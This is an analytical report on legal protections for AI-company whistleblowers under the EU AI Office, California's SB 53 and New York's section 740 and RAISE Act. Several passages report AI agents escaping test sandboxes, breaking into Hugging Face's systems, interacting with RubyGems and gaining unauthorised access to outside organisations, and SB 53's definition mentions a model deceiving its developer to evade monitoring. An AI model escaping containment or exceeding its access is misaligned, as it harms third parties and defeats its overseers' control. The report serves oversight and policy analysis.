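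The Office would probably begin with a request for information. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, companies are legally required to answer, and a company that ignores a request can expect a second one, then a fine if it ignores that too. The Office can also carry out its own evaluation of a model. If it finds a problem, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

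The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The 3% ceiling is half the 6% that the Commission can impose on large platforms under the Digital Services Act.

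Removing a model from the market may be a bigger threat than the fine, but it too has limits. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says a provider could simply say it had fixed the fault or moved to a different model. He wants regulators to spell out in advance what they can demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has solved a safety problem. An EU order would also leave the model on sale elsewhere.

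The Office has more people who can read an AI company's test logs than any other recipient discussed so far. It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that most of the unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández adds in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission, and that Anthropic had offered the agency access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities.

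The Office can also turn to a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission appointed in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Even so, Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the Office needed more political backing, resources and expertise to act immediately. Forty specialists is a respectable number for reading reports from insiders, but a small one for evaluating models from several companies that each employ far more researchers.

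The Commission appears not to have published how many reports the tool has received or whether any has led to an investigation, so the tool's first year offers no evidence about whether insiders trust it.

### The escaped test agents

The Office began using its new powers within weeks. In late August 2026 Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had sent formal requests to some developers of the most advanced models, asking how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside testers, and how they monitored a model's use after release. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

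Two incidents that summer had made the questions about security more pressing. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates these requests to October, though they may be the ones Virkkunen had described in August, which covered much the same topics.

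In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to Stanciuc's account of that report, the investigations could open before the end of the month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

### Does the AI Act apply to a test?

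The companies have a serious argument that the AI Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks it clearly does not. He said that the law's drafters never imagined such escapes, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one the company had put into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

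Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, made the same point to Soares more cautiously. The AI Act is product legislation, and its main concepts are placing a product on the market and putting it into service. An unreleased model fits those concepts poorly, even when it has done damage.

The Commission's two defenses of its authority do not quite match. It told Soares that providers' duties to control systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. An unnamed official, however, told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the law during testing but could act once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official thought the Hugging Face incident qualified because the company has customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

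The comparison explains why the law ought to apply, since it would be odd if a company could avoid the law by causing harm before it released the product. But the exemption's wording still has to allow this. The AI Act says that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to refer to trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and it is hard to apply to an accident.

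According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. It might help the Commission if that model were already on sale, but Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may also cover models never released to the public. If it does, the Commission's case would be considerably stronger. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

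The dispute matters to insiders. An engineer might notice a security hole in a test environment and expect the model to find it. If the unnamed official is right, the Office can do little with her report until the model has escaped and harmed someone in the EU. But the Office could ask the company how it had assessed the risk before any escape if the duties apply throughout a model's life. A company that had ignored her warning would also struggle to claim later that the escape was unforeseeable.

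She would probably be protected in either case. The directive's test is whether she had reasonable grounds to believe that her report concerned a breach, and she could point to the Commission's statement that the duties begin with training. The employer would have to persuade a court that she was unreasonable to rely on that statement.

An insider who reports that a company has concealed an incident may have an easier case. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the AI Act after its models escaped from a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Bot Mutiny, experts on the Scientific Panel were concerned when they met Virkkunen in October that many such incidents might go unreported. The Office cannot easily ask about an incident it has never heard of, but an employee who was there could describe it in a paragraph.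 Anyone at OpenAI who knew about the RubyGems incident in May could already have used the tool, but the directive did not cover reports of AI Act breaches until more than two months later.

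## California's SB 53 and the state attorney general

The engineer whose employer skipped a bioweapons test had good evidence, but no statute required the test. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025, would have helped her. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety policy, called a frontier AI framework, and follow it. Since 1 January 2026, a large developer that skips a test promised in its framework has broken California law, and an employee who tells the state is reporting a violation.

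SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger when nobody has broken a law, though few people and few dangers qualify.

### Which companies the law covers

A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish and follow a framework.

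OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI almost certainly all qualify as large frontier developers, although AI companies seldom publish how much computing they use and the law does not create a public register. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all earn far more than $500 million a year, have since released much more capable models. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold.

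SB 53's whistleblower rules are in California's Labor Code, so they cover only employees whose contracts fall under California law. A researcher in an AI company's London office would have to rely on British law.

### Reporting a violation, reporting a danger

Any employee can report a violation, whatever their job. California's general statute already protected such reports, and SB 53 added to the violations an AI company can commit. A large frontier developer now breaks the law if it:

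- fails to publish its framework or to follow it;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework;
- releases a new model without a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results;
- fails to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it.

The Institute for Law & AI points out that employees have legal protection for the first time when they correct a company's public claims about its safety framework, but only if they report to the authorities.

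Only a "covered employee" can report a danger that breaks no law. The statute defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that causes harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

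It is unclear how many people count as "covered employees" under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI's readings range from only the safety team members who work on catastrophic risk to anyone with some responsibility for information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights. The law's wording gives the wider reading some support, because companies have to report a theft of weights only if it causes death or injury, but the definition of a covered employee also counts thefts that cause loss of property.

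The danger itself must be specific and substantial, and it must result from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
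- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already publicly available in similar form and lawful activity of the federal government. In *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects to the second exclusion because lawful government activity, such as the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, can still be dangerous.

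| | Reporting a violation | Reporting a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Any employee | Covered employees |
| Subject | A breach of federal, state or local law, including SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| Recipients outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency | The attorney general or a federal authority |
| Recipients inside the company | A manager, or an employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | A manager, or another covered employee with that authority |

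Neither route protects a report to the press. Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI both doubt that a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority", a term the law does not define. "Attorney General" almost certainly means California's, because the law refers covered employees to a hotline that the state attorney general runs, though Luskin finds it unclear whether the term means the state or federal official.

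### Why companies and insiders report to different offices

Companies send their incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Large developers also send the Office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Insiders who want to report a danger have to go to the attorney general or a federal authority instead.

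The July 2025 draft of the bill would also have sent incident reports to the attorney general, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The final division of reports between an emergency office and the attorney general makes some sense, because the emergency office needs to know quickly what has happened, and only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking SB 53. Companies may also describe incidents more frankly to an office that cannot sue them.

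This arrangement could lead an insider to report to the wrong agency, though. A safety researcher who warns only the Office of Emergency Services about a danger that breaks no law may have no protection. The Office is a valid recipient if the researcher reports a violation, because the general statute covers reports to any government agency.

The Office's reporting portal may add to the confusion. Both developers and the public can use it, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the public can report only critical safety incidents, most of which involve harm that has already happened. The Office has to review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

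The two offices can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. Before passing them on, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, a list that does not include the insider's identity.

### Secrecy outside and inside the company

Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI both criticise SB 53 for not requiring the attorney general to keep insiders' names confidential. An older law partly fills the gap for covered employees who report danger through the attorney general's hotline, as SB 53 allows. During the initial review of a call, the caller's identity, the employer's name and the information itself must be kept confidential, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* (2025) analysis, from September. The duty doesn't clearly continue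 after that review, and it may not protect insiders who write to the office instead of calling.

SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, so a journalist or an employer's lawyer cannot obtain one with a records request. The exemption does not mention reports from other employees. A report from an engineer outside the safety team could be withheld only if one of the records law's general exemptions applied.

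SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report anonymously within the company. The developer must update the insider every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report. In the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees asked for an anonymous way to reach the board. SB 53 provides one, but only for covered employees.

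The Institute for Law & AI notes that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to work out who sent a report through the channel. The company's own lawyers could run the channel, although their duty is to the company. An employee needs only good faith to use it, but is protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" what they report. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company dismissed them.

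### What a dismissed insider can win

Covered employees who sue must show that their report contributed to their punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report. That standard is well above the usual one in civil cases. Employees who win can recover their lawyers' fees.

Employees can ask a court for an injunction before the trial, for example to stop a dismissal. The judge has to consider whether refusing would deter their colleagues from reporting, and the injunction stays in force if the employer appeals. A lawsuit can last for years, so an early order that keeps an employee in their job may be worth more than compensation at the end.

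SB 53 does not mention back pay or punitive damages, and Luskin expects expensive litigation over what insiders can recover. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's advice to employers, says that covered employees can seek damages for any harm they suffer. The law also leaves other remedies in place, and Luskin acknowledges that California courts already let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy. The omission will therefore probably lengthen and complicate insiders' cases more than it reduces what they recover. Unlike Senator Grassley's federal bill, SB 53 does not stop employers from forcing these disputes into arbitration.

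The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue brings in every 11 minutes or less. The Institute for Law & AI considers the fine too small to deter anyone and expects any deterrence to come from insiders' lawsuits. This is plausible, since the median self-reported pay of Anthropic engineers is more than 50 times the fine.

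SB 53 is stronger on secrecy agreements than the proposed federal bills. A frontier developer may not even enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, through notices at work or in writing every year.

### A falsified safety report

Suppose a large developer claims in its transparency report that its new model gave testers no serious help with nerve agents. A billing-system engineer finds the test results in a shared folder, showing that the model gave expert-level help in a third of the trials. She is not a covered employee on any reasonable reading, but the false statement violates the law, so the general statute protects her if she reports it to the attorney general.

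The company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time, perhaps because the people who wrote the report had never seen the results. She would still be protected, because she had reasonable cause to believe the company had broken the law. But the attorney general would need to know who had seen the results and when. An email in which managers discussed the results before publication could decide the case.

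The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to large frontier developers. If the company had earned $300 million the year before, its false statement would still be illegal and the engineer would still be protected, but the attorney general could not seek the penalty.

### A risk of 40 deaths

A member of an AI company's safety team estimates that a model could help an amateur carry out a chemical attack that would kill about 40 people. The company knows about the estimate and plans to release the model anyway. The researcher is a covered employee, and chemical weapons are on the law's list, but 40 deaths is below the law's threshold of "more than 50".

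The researcher may still qualify. Serious injuries count as well as deaths, and a chemical attack that kills 40 people would probably seriously injure more than ten others. An estimate of 40 may also be the middle of a range that extends well past 50, and the law requires only a foreseeable and material risk of reaching the threshold. A careful insider would include the injuries and the range in the report, because the employer's lawyers could easily argue that "about 40 deaths" alone falls below the threshold.

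If the model is instead likely to help with 100 separate poisonings that kill four people each, the expected toll is ten times higher, but no single incident comes near the threshold. The researcher would also not be protected for reporting that a chatbot's bad medical advice could kill thousands, because medical advice is not one of the listed kinds of danger. The researcher could use the other route if the company had promised in its framework to fix the problem before release, since breaking that promise would be a violation regardless of the number of deaths.

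The Institute for Law & AI says no other law of this kind has such a threshold. It worries that potential whistleblowers will stay silent because the harm from a new technology is so hard to calculate. Insiders need only reasonable cause to believe that the risk was foreseeable and material, so Luskin overstates the burden in saying they would have to show that it was. But someone deciding whether to risk their career would still have to guess how a judge would view their estimate of the harm.

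### A contractor who finds a dangerous capability

SB 53, like California's general whistleblower statute, covers only employees. A developer might hire a specialist on a three-month contract to probe its model for weaknesses, and she might find that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. If she told the company's managers, they did nothing, and she then went to the attorney general, neither law would protect her, even though she may understand the danger better than anyone on staff. The company could end her contract and might try to enforce her nondisclosure agreement.

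A contractor might argue that she is really an employee. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could work for contractors who spend years working full-time for one company. Greenberg Traurig warns AI developers that California defines employment broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers of the same person. The argument is much weaker for a specialist on a three-month contract.

The public portal at the Office of Emergency Services would not help a tester much if she found a dangerous capability, because that is not yet an incident. Her best option in California may be to explain the finding to a covered employee, who could report it with protection. If the model is on sale in the EU, she could also send the finding anonymously to the AI Office.

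### What the legislature removed

The contractor would have had a better case under the July draft of SB 53. That draft would have protected contractors and all employees who reported a catastrophic risk, and barred developers from silencing outside firms that assess those risks. Lawmakers rewrote much of the bill before passing it.

| | Drafts from summer 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report a lawful danger | All employees, and contractors | Covered employees |
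| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| How the harm arises | From a single incident, scheme or course of conduct | From a single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists one | The model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The lower casualty threshold helps insiders, while the other changes mostly favour companies. According to the committee's September analysis, lawmakers narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", with changes that included removing contractors, dropping audits and reducing the penalty. Lawmakers last amended the bill on 5 September, according to Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025), a record of its progress. The Assembly passed it a week later by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed the next day by 29 to 8.

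In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a San Francisco Public Press report, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Trade groups had argued that California already had strong whistleblower laws and should not write special ones for one industry. They preferred to protect only reports of illegal acts, because researchers often disagree about what is risky and companies need to know which reports the law protects.

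Their point about clarity is fair, and SB 53's vague definition of a covered employee has made the problem worse. But they were wrong to claim that existing law was enough. They told lawmakers that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report dangers to public health or safety, but it mainly covers reports of fraud.

### Was the compromise worth it?

Anthropic's letter to the committee supporting the bill makes the best case for a narrow law. Several leading developers already published safety policies voluntarily, but competition gave them a growing incentive to weaken those policies. SB 53 made those promises binding on every large developer, so a careful company would not lose ground to competitors by keeping them. Anthropic also preferred disclosure rules to the technical requirements of SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

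Newsom's veto of SB 1047 made compromise sensible, because a stronger bill would have protected nobody if he had rejected it too. But the veto does not explain why contractors were dropped from SB 53. Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. The expert report he commissioned afterwards left open whether a whistleblower law should cover contractors. Protecting people who test models for danger would have placed very little burden on a responsible developer.

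Critics have sometimes made the law sound weaker than it is. Luskin calls it "all but unusable" for whistleblowers, and Winshell (2025) makes a similar criticism in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. These criticisms are partly valid for employees who report a lawful danger. They do not apply to the billing engineer, who needs no special job title or estimate of deaths. Luskin also objects that people should not have to wait for a death or a theft before they can report, but the law does not require them to wait. The list of incidents determines which employees are covered, and those employees can report a danger before anything has gone wrong.

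Ganz and Koch's deeper criticism, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, is that the law leaves the job of warning the government to an employee who may lose their career by doing it. Companies have to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but if they find a specific new danger in a model already on sale, they don't have to tell the state until it has caused harm. Ganz and Koch would prefer the state to demand the information from the company, and they suggest that the Office of Emergency Services could do this by setting detailed requirements for risk assessments. That may be optimistic, since the statute lets the Office set up a way for companies to submit their summaries but does not clearly let it decide what the assessments must contain.

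### Can the two offices judge a report?

The law sends reports to the same hotline even when the attorney general needs different expertise to assess them. If an insider says that a company skipped a test its framework required, a competent lawyer can compare the framework with the company's records, much as federal investigators could compare Twitter's conduct with its 2011 settlement. To assess a report that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the attorney general needs a biologist and someone who can test the model.

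According to a fiscal analysis for the California Legislature, the attorney general's department expected to need about $2 million a year for a small team of eight staff, plus outside consultants. The eight were to be attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries in its consumer protection section, so knowledge of advanced AI would presumably have come mostly from the consultants. That estimate covered an earlier version of the bill, under which the department would also have handled companies' incident reports. By comparison, the EU AI Office's safety unit alone has more than 40 people. Ganz and Koch report that the attorney general's office has since announced that it is hiring an AI expert.

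When Koch's organisation, the whistleblowing charity AIWI, surveyed employees of leading AI companies, every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer such a survey are probably more worried than their colleagues, but it is still striking that none of them expressed confidence.

The Office of Emergency Services has hired at least one person who knows SB 53 well. Michael Chen joined the Office after co-writing *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of how California should put the law into practice. California is competing with AI companies for such people. Another of the study's writers now works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers works at OpenAI.

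The Carnegie study describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and then verifies what they claim. It says California still needs to build its ability to evaluate models and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. It also lists how officials sort incoming information about incidents among the early choices that will shape the system for years.

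SB 53 gives the state few ways to verify companies' safety claims. A company may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes and must keep the full versions for five years, but the law does not say that the attorney general can demand them. SB 1047, which was vetoed, did say so. SB 53 also does not let the attorney general inspect a laboratory, test a model or stop a release. Insiders are therefore one of the few sources that could show the state that a published safety report is false.

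If an insider reports a danger that breaks no law, the attorney general has no violation to sue over. The office could still warn the governor, the legislature or the federal government, and might persuade the company to reconsider. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks either.

### Plans to widen the law

When OpenAI's models escaped into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the incident exposed a gap in SB 53's definitions. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. No deaths or injuries were reported from the break-in, so OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report it. An employee who told the state that the company had kept quiet about such an escape would have had to rely on a suspected breach of another law, such as one against hacking.

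On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to gather experts and recommend changes within two months. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the ideas under consideration, including counting loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face break-in as critical safety incidents and placing independent inspectors inside frontier companies' laboratories to carry out regular audits.

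A wider definition of a critical safety incident could also cover more employees, since the term "covered employee" includes people who manage the risk of these incidents. Someone who secures test environments, for example, would have a much stronger claim to protection. But the legislature would also have to amend the Labor Code, which has its own definition of a critical safety incident. If lawmakers changed only the rules for companies, OpenAI would have to report more incidents, but no additional employees would be covered.

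Resident inspectors would give insiders a knowledgeable person to talk to and give the state a way to check what they said. Newsom had already signed SB 813, which sets up a system of approved independent verifiers, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The experts' recommendations were due on 16 November and were not yet public when Moses wrote. California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so new requirements approved in 2027 would probably not apply until 2028, unless lawmakers passed an urgent measure by a two-thirds vote.

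### The first year of reports

Nobody outside the state government knows how many insiders have used SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, combined figures on insiders' disclosures. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for companies' incident reports.

The attorney general's report need only include disclosures from covered employees, so one like the billing engineer's might not appear in it. The law also does not require the attorney general to say how many disclosures led to an investigation or a penalty, although Britain's financial regulator does so. If the first report shows only a few disclosures, it will be hard to tell whether insiders had little to report, did not trust the office or were unsure that the law covered them.

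## New York's reporting portal and AI oversight office

New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, would probably protect a contractor who finds that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen and tells the state. She would have no protection in California. Section 740 covers individual contractors and protects reports of danger as well as lawbreaking. It applies to private employers in every industry and has no provisions about AI.

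In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James asked AI workers to report unsafe practices, and in November she announced a unit to enforce AI laws. A separate office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the largest AI developers under the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The attorney general's appeal to AI workers

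James's alert directs people to her office's whistleblower portal. Workers with relevant inside knowledge and others with information about possible violations can use it, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The office wants to know how companies develop their AI products, and especially whether they break state or federal law in the process. The alert does not name a company or an investigation.

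By then AI agents had broken out of several test environments and hacked other companies, as Spangler (2026) notes in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. James's office said it can already bring civil cases over hacking, fraud and privacy breaches, including alleged violations of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It can also enforce the state's SHIELD Act, which requires companies to take reasonable care of the data they hold. An insider who knows how a model escaped could therefore report the escape as possible hacking. The company might reply that nobody intended the break-in, a strong defence because hacking laws generally require intent.

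Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets Attorney General Letitia James sue over repeated or persistent illegality in business, and issue subpoenas before she does. If an insider describes a test log without attaching it, her investigators can demand the log from the company.

The portal is older than the alert and takes reports about any industry. According to FindKnowDo's *N.Y. AG Launches Online "Whistleblower Portal"*, when the portal opened, people who wanted to stay anonymous had to reach it through the Tor browser, which hides a user's internet address. They then received a unique code for further messages. Investigators can use the code to ask what a test measured without learning who sent the results. Tor gives little protection if the insider installs it on a company laptop.

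James's office also accepts confidential reports from people who give their names. Section 740 does not require the recipient of a report to keep the insider's name secret, so these insiders depend mainly on the office's promise of confidentiality. The statute also sets no deadline for a reply, whereas the EU's AI Office has set one for itself.

### A danger with no minimum number of deaths

Under section 740, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for telling a supervisor or a public body about a practice that the employee reasonably believes breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger standard is much the same as the one in Senator Grassley's federal bill. Until January 2022 an employee needed both a violation and a danger. Lawmakers then made either one sufficient and extended the statute to former employees and individuals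 working as independent contractors.

Under section 740, the researcher who expects a model to help with a chemical attack that kills 40 people would not need to count the injured or argue about the top of the range, as she would in California. Her report would also qualify if she expected 100 separate poisonings with four deaths each. A colleague could report that a chatbot's medical advice was likely to kill people, although SB 53 does not list this as a catastrophic risk. The billing engineer could report any of these dangers too, because section 740 has no equivalent of SB 53's "covered employee".

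The requirement that a danger be "specific" still excludes general fears, such as an engineer's belief that advanced AI will probably end badly. An engineer with test results for a particular model may well meet it. Harm to property is also harder to report in New York than in California. A California safety researcher can report a model that might steal $2 billion without human oversight, because SB 53 counts losses above $1 billion. New York courts have held that financial fraud alone does not endanger public health or safety, so a New York researcher would probably need to show that someone was breaking the law.

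Many AI insiders discover dangers in the course of their work. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) warns that employers may deny such people protection by arguing that they were "merely doing their job". Section 740 rules out this argument because it applies whether or not the report was part of the employee's duties. It also protects people who give information to an official investigation or refuse to take part in the practice at issue. The guide recommends both protections.

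The contractor's protection depends on how the developer hired her. If she signed a contract as an individual and has no employees of her own, section 740 treats her as the developer's employee. If she works for a testing firm, the firm is her employer, and the statute probably would not stop the developer from ending the firm's contract because of her report. An outside researcher who tests the model without pay would have no employer to sue.

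Section 740's list of public bodies includes state and federal agencies, police forces, courts, Congress, the state legislature and their individual members, but not the press. An insider in Manhattan who tells a US senator about a danger is therefore protected, whereas protection for the same disclosure under SB 53 is doubtful.

### Telling a supervisor first

To be protected from retaliation for going to a public body, an employee must first make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor about the problem and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct it. Someone who goes straight to the anonymous portal may lose a retaliation case if the employer later identifies her. But if she tells her supervisor first, the employer will know whom to suspect when investigators call.

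The law excuses her from this step if she reasonably believes one of several things, including that:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety;
- telling the supervisor would lead to concealment or the destruction of evidence;
- the supervisor already knows about the problem and will not correct it.

The last exception suits cases where managers have read a risk assessment and approved the release anyway. An insider who plans to rely on this exception should record who knew about the danger and when.

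An employee who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. A court can order reinstatement, lost pay and legal fees, and can add punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. SB 53 gives employees a stronger position on proof because it holds employers to a standard of clear and convincing evidence, which New York does not require. A New York court may make an employee pay the employer's legal fees if the claim had no basis in law or fact.

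### The missing retaliation clause

Published accounts disagree about whether the RAISE Act itself protects whistleblowers. The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, included a section on the "protections, rights and obligations of employees". According to Whistleblowers Blog's *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*, the bill would have barred large developers from retaliating against employees who disclosed AI risks, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee. The law firm Jones Walker says the statute bans retaliation.

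The final version of the Act does not include the clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate Bill 8828, repealed the earlier article in full. The replacement has no section on employees and no ban on retaliation. Section 1422, which previously contained the employee protections, now contains the rules on incident reports.

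The loss is modest for people who work in New York, because the final Act preserves rights under other laws and section 740 is broad. But the final Act borrowed much of its wording from SB 53 and left out the parts that help insiders. It does not require developers to give New York staff an anonymous internal channel, and it does not ban contracts that stop staff from reporting.

### What developers must tell the state

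The RAISE Act matches SB 53 in its thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk, and its rules on safety frameworks and false statements. From January, if an AI company skips a test for bioweapons risk that it promised to run, an engineer who works there in New York will be able to report this as a violation of the law as well as a danger.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, compared with California's $1 million per violation. She can seek these penalties only from large frontier developers. Insiders cannot sue a company for breaking the Act.

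Companies in New York have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours run from when the company decides that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The sensible reading is that the period starts at whichever comes first, since otherwise a company could gain time by delaying its decision.

Suppose an engineer tells her managers on Monday morning that someone has stolen a model's weights and used them in an attack that injured several people. The managers meet on Thursday, decide that an incident has occurred, and report it on Friday. Counting from their decision, they took one day. But the engineer's message would show that they had enough information on Monday and missed the deadline, and only someone inside the company is likely to know that.

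### Two offices that divide the work

Companies send incident reports to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services. As in California, large developers also submit regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November.

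The attorney general announced a new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and help enforce state laws on chatbots' responses to suicidal users and on chatbot features that may harm children, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit is part of the attorney general's Economic Justice Division and will share its AI expertise with the rest of the office (James, *Here's What My Office Did This Week*, 2026).

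| | Attorney general | DIGIT |
|---|---|---|
| What insiders can report | Unsafe or illegal AI development | Critical safety incidents |
| Anonymous reports | Accepted through the portal | No guarantee in the Act |
| Penalties it can seek or impose | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration, plus unpaid fees |
| Power to write rules under the RAISE Act | No | Yes |
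| Funding | State budget | Fees on large frontier developers |

DIGIT is the wrong place for most insiders to start. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to it, but a skipped test or a dangerous test result does not count as one. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the office must review developers' reports and "may review" those from the public, as in California.

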